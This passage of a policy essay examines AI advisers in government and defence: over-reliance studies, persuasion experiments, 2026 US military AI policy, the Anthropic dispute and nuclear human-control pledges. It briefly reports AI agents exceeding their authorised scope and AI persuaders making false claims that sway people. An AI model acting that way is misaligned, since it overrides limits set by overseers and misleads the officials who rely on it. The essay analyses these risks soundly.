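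Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If politicians are similar, a minister who has just started using chatbots may be more likely to rely on them too much than one who has never used them.

Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often both groups followed wrong advice when they received it. Using a statistical model, the researchers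 estimate that the chance of following wrong advice when it was given was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would waste much of the system's value, but this figure is probably too high. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total, so it seems to include people who started with the right answer and kept it. Still, ignoring correct information from a machine can be as deadly as trusting wrong information. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner despite correct information from the ship's combat system.

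The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public, and already knew more about AI, so the study cannot show that training made the difference. They could also check the advice by looking at the shape of a wing, while a general has no such simple way to check a recommended strategy. An official who reads 200 recommendations a day will also be more tired than someone doing ten short tasks.

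Officials could become worse at checking AI as it improves. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an AI adviser is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch half of its mistakes, so they miss a mistake in 5% of cases. A better adviser might be wrong in 2% of cases while officials catch a tenth of its mistakes, so they miss one in 1.8% of cases. The government would make fewer mistakes even though its officials had almost stopped checking. But it would have lost most of its protection against an enemy who had tampered with the system, because officials would no longer expect it to be wrong.

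### Advisers that change people's minds

An adviser that argues well could steer even a leader who reads everything carefully. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a persuader and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told participants which.

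Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. After being coached with the AI that had beaten them, they did not do significantly better. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

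AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

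This suggests a protection that is weaker than a ban but easy to adopt. A Cabinet office could limit AI briefings to a page and give ministers a day to think before they reply. Ministers would lose some useful information, but they could check 12 claims more easily than 37.

Ministers differ from paid survey participants in their access to experts and their party loyalties, and AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew the issue well. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when measured between five and ten months later. But a minister might consult the same AI adviser every morning, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

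The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, which an honest government would not do with its own adviser. The danger is greatest if someone outside the government controls the system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for, so a company might influence every government that bought its adviser. Reserving the final decision for a human would not prevent that influence.

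### From exercises to real leadership

The rates of nuclear use depend heavily on invented rules, so they carry over badly to real governments. The instability matters more, because a system that changes its recommendation when the language changes will probably do something similar with a real intelligence report. The persuasion results should apply fairly well to written briefings but less well to meetings, where a trusted colleague can interrupt.

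The experiments also leave out things that could make AI more dangerous or more useful. During 2026, AI agents from several laboratories exceeded the authority their developers had given them. A test in which a model chooses from a list of actions cannot detect this, because every action on the list is allowed. An AI adviser in a real crisis could also use satellite images and years of diplomatic cables, while the models in these experiments had little more than a written description.

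To show that human-led decision-making is at a disadvantage, researchers would have to run the same contest with experienced officers or diplomats deciding alone, deciding with AI advice, and handing the decisions to AI. In each case they would face skilled people trying to deceive them. Judges who did not know which arrangement they were scoring would count lives, costs and wars avoided as well as territory. If AI alone beat humans alone but did no better than humans with AI advice, banning AI advice would seem to put a state at a disadvantage, but reserving decisions for humans would not.

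A state that restricts AI should worry if AI alone clearly outperforms humans advised by the same AI. If the gap disappeared when officers had another ten minutes, the state would be at a disadvantage only in urgent work such as missile defence. The disadvantage would be lasting if the gap remained after officers had trained with the system and had enough time to think, and if it stayed the same or grew with each new generation of models.

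Such a test would also need to be very large, because one disaster could outweigh a thousand small improvements. To be 95% confident that a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one crisis in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 independent crises without a catastrophe. They can simulate that many, but they would have to show that the simulated crises resemble real ones, and there have been far too few real nuclear crises to check this.

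## Defence policies that cite rivals as a reason to loosen limits

Governments are changing their military AI rules without waiting for experiments on that scale. In 2026 American leaders described a race with adversaries and told officials to remove obstacles to using AI, which closely resembles the competitive pressure in the two-state game. But a government that mentions a rival may still keep its limits, or may drop them for unrelated reasons. To attribute a dropped limit to competition, we would need some evidence that the government would have kept it without the rival.

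### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race that speed will win. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In the two-state game, this means Hegseth thinks falling behind (*l*) is worse than relying on AI (*r*), but he doesn't estimate how bad either would be. He mentions adversaries and "the enemy" without naming a country.

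The memo set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, contracts, hiring, testing and certification. Some of these are probably ordinary red tape. Making a team wait a year for permission to connect software to a network, for example, doesn't protect anyone's judgement. But testing is how the department would learn that a model becomes more aggressive under a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's war games. Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to look for such problems.

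One of the memo's seven main projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Decision support would leave the choice to an officer, but kill chain execution could extend to firing the weapon. The memo doesn't specify which steps need human approval. Another project, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.

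The department will judge these projects by how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will largely depend on the results. The memo sets no measure of how often officers catch a bad recommendation, so a project leader who reports on speed every month has a reason to shorten human review. Exercises that make little use of AI also face a budget review, so officers may get less practice at deciding without AI, which they would have to do if an enemy corrupted the system.

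The memo omits the department's 2020 ethical principles, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hegseth's section on "responsible AI" instead covers diversity policies and companies that restrict how the military uses their models. Omitting the principles does not repeal them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised the omission but noted that Hegseth had not rescinded the department's preference for human control. But he told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

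Staff were already following the older guidelines unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches staff about the tenets was allowed to hire 10 people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026. Leaving posts empty is an easy way to weaken a guideline without repealing it. However, ten projects can't represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the audit doesn't show that Hegseth's memo caused the gaps.

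### The rule on human judgement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each strike. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, so they still apply to weapons even though Hegseth's memo omits them.

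When the department reissued the directive, an official said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Both descriptions suggest that the rule has lasted through several administrations since 2012 partly because it gives commanders so much freedom that a rival's progress creates little need to repeal it. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how much the reviews restrain anyone, because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

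President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the military with bureaucracy while competitors used AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. This is the clearest case of a government using one document both to cite rivals' weak limits and to order a revision of its own.

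In the memorandum, Trump asked for AI systems that respect the chain of command and required them to be reliable and controllable, but he did not order a looser rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that the update could radically change American policy, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). An article in Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the directive mainly needed clearer definitions.

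The deadline passed on September 3. Nearly two weeks later, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule on human judgement. The department does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, insisted in November on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. So the rule probably still stands. Each yearly review will give officials a chance to weaken it, or to tighten it after an accident.

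Trump did drop some limits directly. His memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying guidance. The guidance forbade, among other things, removing the human from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A new policy or the classified annex to Trump's memorandum could restore that ban. Congress has separately declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The repeal therefore removed one of several safeguards, and there is no public evidence that nuclear procedures have changed.

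A revised directive could also cover more. The present text concerns weapon systems, so it applies more clearly to a drone that picks its own target than to software that recommends 50 targets to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. If the department did this and kept the requirement for human judgement, the directive would cover some of the AI advisers that most limits leave out.

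### The dispute with Anthropic

The most public fight over a limit in 2026 was about one set by a company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department had started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 it insisted on "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Four months later, Hegseth's memo made similar wording standard in the department's AI contracts.

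Anthropic says that it gave up every restriction except these two. The department wanted the law to be the only restriction, and argued that a supplier able to build refusals into its model might make it unreliable during an operation. On February 27, 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on March 3, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

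The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed:

- On August 27, a federal court in California set aside the designation under one statute. That law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit. The judge also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).
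- On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This statute covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

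The department can therefore keep Claude out despite losing in California. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

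The government rejected a private limit on top of its own rules but repealed none of those rules, and neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are wise. There is a respectable argument for rejecting such limits, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and no army wants a supplier to be able to disable its equipment during a war. Trump's June memorandum made this general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system without the government's approval. But once software has replaced the soldiers and officials who might have objected to an unlawful order, a supplier that refuses is one of the few outsiders who can obstruct it. The coup argument is therefore a reason to want a replacement for that check, such as inspectors who report to Congress.

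Both sides could cite competition with other countries, though it was not central to the legal reasoning. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank backed the department and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

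### Critics and defenders of the American policy

Critics doubt that keeping a human in the process will preserve human control if the process gets faster. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person approving a strike often lacks the time or information to challenge a recommendation. On this view, humans could lose real control even if the department left Directive 3000.09 unchanged.

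The department is also losing some of its ability to tell whether AI makes more targeting mistakes than people do. Officials need good records of who was killed and why to make that comparison. According to Military Times, an inspector general's review in May found that staff working on civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, funding for their data platform had ended and a senior committee had stopped meeting. In terms of the game, the government would be assuming that *r* is small while doing less to measure it.

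In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline on military grounds. He warned that autonomous weapons might attack American troops, and that the United States could lose the use of foreign bases after an accident abroad. He added that an enemy might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the military had rushed into service. On this reasoning, competition with rivals is a reason to take more time.

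Defenders reply that AI can make strikes more precise and protect soldiers, and that commanders remain responsible for what they order. Michael also says that the military is still conservative about using AI in war and relies more on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigators to develop targets. His reassurance would be more convincing if the government published more. The United States used an AI targeting system in planning a strike that hit a girls' school in Iran in February 2026 and killed more than 100 people, but it has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI contributed to the mistake.

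The case for loosening limits is strongest where delay kills people. On September 28 Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and ordered faster safety and legal reviews. He did not change the rules on when troops may use such systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders at a base under drone attack have an obvious reason to want approval in days instead of months. There is rarely such a reason to rush approval of a surveillance tool or a planning assistant, yet Hegseth's January memo applies the same wartime approach to almost everything.

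### What China's documents promise

Trump's claim that competitors care little about human oversight is hard to check. China's published policies mostly promise such oversight, but they are poor evidence of what its officers do.

In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Chinese Communist Party describes more intense rivalry between great powers. It calls for China to take the lead in applying AI and to speed up the development of its unmanned and intelligent forces. It also calls for better laws and ethical rules on AI and repeats that it has absolute leadership over the armed forces. The party therefore uses competition to justify more AI, but does not openly withdraw a limit.

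China's civilian policy follows a similar pattern. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Two months later, China's internet regulator and planning agency issued guidelines on large AI models in government. The guidelines encourage agencies to use models to help with decisions such as emergency response and policy evaluation, but treat the models as assistants to officials, much as China's highest court treats AI as an assistant to judges. How well this limit holds will depend on local officials, who may feel more pressure to show high adoption than to show that they rejected some of the models' advice.

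In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority and admitted that Chinese forces lagged far behind the leading militaries. But the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has little recent experience of war, might want AI advisers for its commanders even if no rival had them. For years its publications have carried complaints about officers who cannot assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions.

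In China, party control of the army is a reason to keep limits. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a PLA college had built an AI commander to run simulated wars, but had confined it to the laboratory because the party does not let a machine command troops. This limit protects the leadership's power rather than citizens' rights, so it may last, though for a reason Danaher would not endorse. China's leaders might also loosen it if they came to trust obedient software more than their generals. A system that gave them tighter control over the army would fit the principle of party command, even if it left field officers little to decide.

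Scholars in each country also read the other's documents. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examined Trump's June memorandum, including its restrictions on AI suppliers. A memorandum that accuses competitors of weak oversight may therefore look to readers in Beijing like a sign that Washington is relaxing its own oversight. In the assurance game, each state keeps its limit only if it expects the other to do the same, so this impression could weaken a limit before either state changes its practice.

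### Other reasons to loosen the rules

Domestic politics explains much of the American policy. Trump presented his memorandum partly as a correction of previous administrations' mistakes, and Hegseth attacked "utopian idealism" and diversity policies. The Department of Homeland Security has also loosened its rules, citing innovation and risk management. It kept its ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or the denial of benefits, but its chief AI officer can now grant waivers even for prohibited uses where the law allows, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Competition with rivals cannot be the whole explanation, because a department that works mostly inside the country has made similar changes.

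Companies that sell AI to the military gain from faster purchasing. On the day the department announced the strategy, Hegseth announced that its networks would get Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Neither fact proves lobbying. Lobbying would be a much more plausible explanation for the 30-day target for new models than for the "any lawful use" clause, which takes away suppliers' power to set conditions.

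Cost matters most for drones. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply cheap unmanned systems across the armed forces, and the project's leaders want it to start operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Part of its mission is "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The war in Ukraine supports this argument, since drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But a country can buy large numbers of drones and still require a person to choose their targets.

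| Policy | Rival cited | Limit dropped | Evidence that the rival was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's January 2026 memo | Unnamed adversaries | A board may waive non-statutory rules; suppliers may not restrict lawful uses | His stated reason, alongside domestic ones |
| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | Competitors with little oversight | Biden's guidance rescinded; Directive 3000.09 under revision | His stated reason, with no examples given |
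| Exclusion of Anthropic | Not central to the rulings | A company's limits, not the state's | Weak |
| Homeland Security's AI policy | None reported | An official may waive prohibited uses | None |
| Counter-drone memo | Drone threats | Faster reviews; rules on use unchanged | Plausible, since the threat is direct |
| China's 2026–2030 recommendations | Great-power rivalry | None openly | None |

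Michael estimates that China is six months to a year behind the United States in AI, which makes the fear of falling behind look less urgent. The fear could still be sincere, since leaders in the model by Armstrong and colleagues take the biggest risks when their lead is small. But officials who want to overcome a slow bureaucracy would also have reason to cite a foreign rival, whether or not the gap was closing, and their public memos would probably look much like those of officials who feared falling behind.

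Competition with rivals has not removed every check. In September the Pentagon began requiring a human to review and approve any change AI makes to software functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

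The revised Directive 3000.09 should show more clearly than any of the speeches whether competition is the reason for loosening limits. If the department ends senior review only for weapons that must react as fast as ones a rival has already deployed, competition will be a convincing explanation. If it ends the review for all systems, including those that no rival has and that face no deadline, politics or convenience will be a more likely explanation.

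## Agreements between rivals to keep humans in control, and earlier precedents

A government that worries about a rival's looser rules can loosen its own or try to get the rival to keep some rules too. Since 2024, several nuclear powers have tried to get rivals to keep some rules, mostly by declaring that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These declarations aren't legally binding and don't come with inspections, but they show which decisions rivals are willing to reserve for humans while competing over almost everything else.

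### The pledge on nuclear weapons

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to leaving nuclear decisions to humans, and invited China and Russia to say the same. China did so on November 16, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

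In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. China's official summary of the meeting echoed the statement, Dawn reported. This suggests that China was willing to have it quoted back, because a government can easily leave things out of its own summary.

Biden and Xi's pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could detect incoming missiles, estimate whether the attack is real and recommend a response without breaching the pledge, as long as a president gave the order. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently, but did not name any other decision that a human must make.

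### The General Assembly's resolution

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly went further by adopting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons, including any part that uses AI. That system includes the sensors and messages that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. The Assembly also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

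The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

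France, Britain and the United States voted against the text, which demanded that humans stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Speaking for all three in its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France objected that the text did not include enough about AI's potential benefits. In the same paragraph, the three countries repeated that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, as they say they already do.

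Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the other explanations. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. China's reasoning resembled that of the Western powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out some risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose about them. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding text.

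That seems more convincing than the objection about benefits, since the resolution does not ban AI from nuclear systems. A disarmament group that supported the resolution noted this as a weakness in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that year, after voting for a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the US delegation called the text a step towards "a global governance regime". Russia told the same UN committee that there were no convincing arguments for limiting any weapon that uses AI, according to Acheson (2025) in *Tech Won't Save Us*.

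A state that rejects a UN text may therefore still accept its principle. India abstained on the resolution, but in the Assembly's disarmament debate in October 2026 it said that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The nuclear powers have mostly avoided forums where other countries could question them about human control. All nine skipped a conference reviewing the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, where 75 states called for full human control over nuclear arsenals, ETV Bharat's Telugu service reported in December.

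The American position also became less clear in June 2026, when President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's guidance on AI, including its rule on nuclear decisions. Trump may not have intended to change nuclear procedures, but a Chinese official could no longer cite that guidance as evidence that the United States was carrying out its pledge.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on managing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The May and September meetings produced agreements that included communicating better about AI risks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After the September summit in Washington, the United States announced a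 channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). These arrangements could help the two governments explain an accident to each other, but they don't reserve any decision for humans.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and Reuters carried his remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He used "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the administration's name for AI, and described the agreement in three ways:

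- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The three versions would apply differently to an air-defence battery that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The first would require a human to take part each time it fired. The second might allow the battery, depending on what counts as "major". The third would probably allow it, since a human would have started the operation long before the battery fired. In all three, "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to pressing a button to approve a recommendation, so an officer with only nominal control might satisfy the agreement.

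It is also unclear how far China shares Bessent's understanding. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not respond to a request for comment before publication.

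Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three leaders agreed to a declaration reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The promised dialogue would be an obvious place to ask Russia for the pledge that China gave in Lima.

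Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said the United States must stay ahead in AI. These positions are compatible, but an agreement recorded only in an interview is easy to abandon, because a future administration could give a different account of what the leaders said.

### Autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have been going on for more than a decade and involve far more countries. These weapons choose their own targets, so the person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Software that only recommends targets to an officer does not fit that description.

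The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before its review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of the year. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

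Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the countries agreed to "develop" a pact because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention under which the talks were held works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

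In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These states could move the subject to another forum, where a majority is enough, and write a treaty without the opponents. The treaty might put some moral pressure on the major military powers, but it would not bind them, so it would give little protection to a country that feared American or Russian weapons.

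| Text or statement | Who accepted it | What it reserves for humans | Does it cover AI advice? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Each side's written summary |
| Statement to the UN, October 2025 | France, Britain, United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Partly, through "informing" | Explanation of a vote |
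| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Partly; AI may remain in the system | Non-binding resolution |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States and China, on Bessent's account | Involvement in military decisions, or in major ones | Unclear | Interview |
| Geneva, November 2026 | Parties to the weapons convention | Nothing yet | No | Two-year mandate to develop an instrument |

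### Why nuclear launch is the easiest case

Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch would save little useful time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine might take 10 to 15 minutes. An automatic system could respond in seconds, but a country with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours after an attack, so the ten minutes its president needs to think give an enemy little reason to strike.

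An accidental nuclear launch could kill millions of people and could not be undone. If an automatic launch system had a one in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year, the chance of at least one accidental launch over 50 years would be about 5%. If two rivals each had such a system, it would be nearly 10%. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

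A mistaken nuclear launch would hurt both sides, whichever made it, so an American president has nearly as much reason to want a human in charge of China's missiles as of America's. Leaders also have a selfish reason to agree, since few would want another person or a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. In the two-state game, nuclear launch is probably a case where each state keeps the limit whatever its rival does.

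If so, the Lima pledge is weak evidence that rivals can restrain each other, because they may have promised only what they would have done anyway. The pledge could still discourage a later government from changing its mind, or reassure a rival that would otherwise suspect the worst.

Some states gain more from automation than others, because a country with few missiles and no secure submarines might lose its whole arsenal, or its leader, in a surprise attack. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than software, but the law shows how fear of a surprise attack can make a leader willing to give up the final decision. North Korea also voted against resolution 80/23.

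Even for the major powers, reserving the launch decision for humans solves only part of the problem. Mennesson and Harjani point out that very little real data exists to train or test AI for nuclear command. An enemy could corrupt what data there is, and operators under pressure may trust the output too much. A president who has eight minutes and a screen showing a 97% probability of attack will formally be in control, but everything he knows about the attack may come from the system. In Payne's war games, one model became much more aggressive under a deadline, which is a reason to worry about what such a system would recommend.

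### Cabinet decisions

No pledge between states covers the ordinary business of a Cabinet, and rivals have no obvious reason to want one. Shared fear makes a nuclear pledge possible. But if a foreign government lets AI write its budget and gets it badly wrong, its own citizens suffer most of the damage, and a rival might even be pleased.

The advantage of delegation is also harder to judge. Better decisions on taxes, schools or research could make a country considerably richer over 20 years, which would matter more to its power than saving ten minutes in a nuclear crisis. But ministers have time to take AI's advice and still make these decisions themselves, so a rule that a human must decide the budget could survive without cooperation from foreign governments.

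Some Cabinet decisions frighten other countries, such as whether to mobilise troops, blockade a port or answer an attack on a ship, because a mistake could start a war. An agreement of the kind Bessent described, under which no major military operation begins without a human, would cover many of these decisions wherever a Cabinet makes them. But ministers could still all follow the same AI adviser, so two governments could keep the agreement and still go to war on an AI's recommendation.

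A broader pledge would also raise objections about sovereignty. The Chinese Communist Party would hardly let American inspectors study how its leaders reach decisions, and an American president would be just as unwilling to share his morning briefing with Chinese inspectors. Countries that want human ministers to make political decisions will therefore have to rely mostly on their own laws and voters.

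### Checking on software

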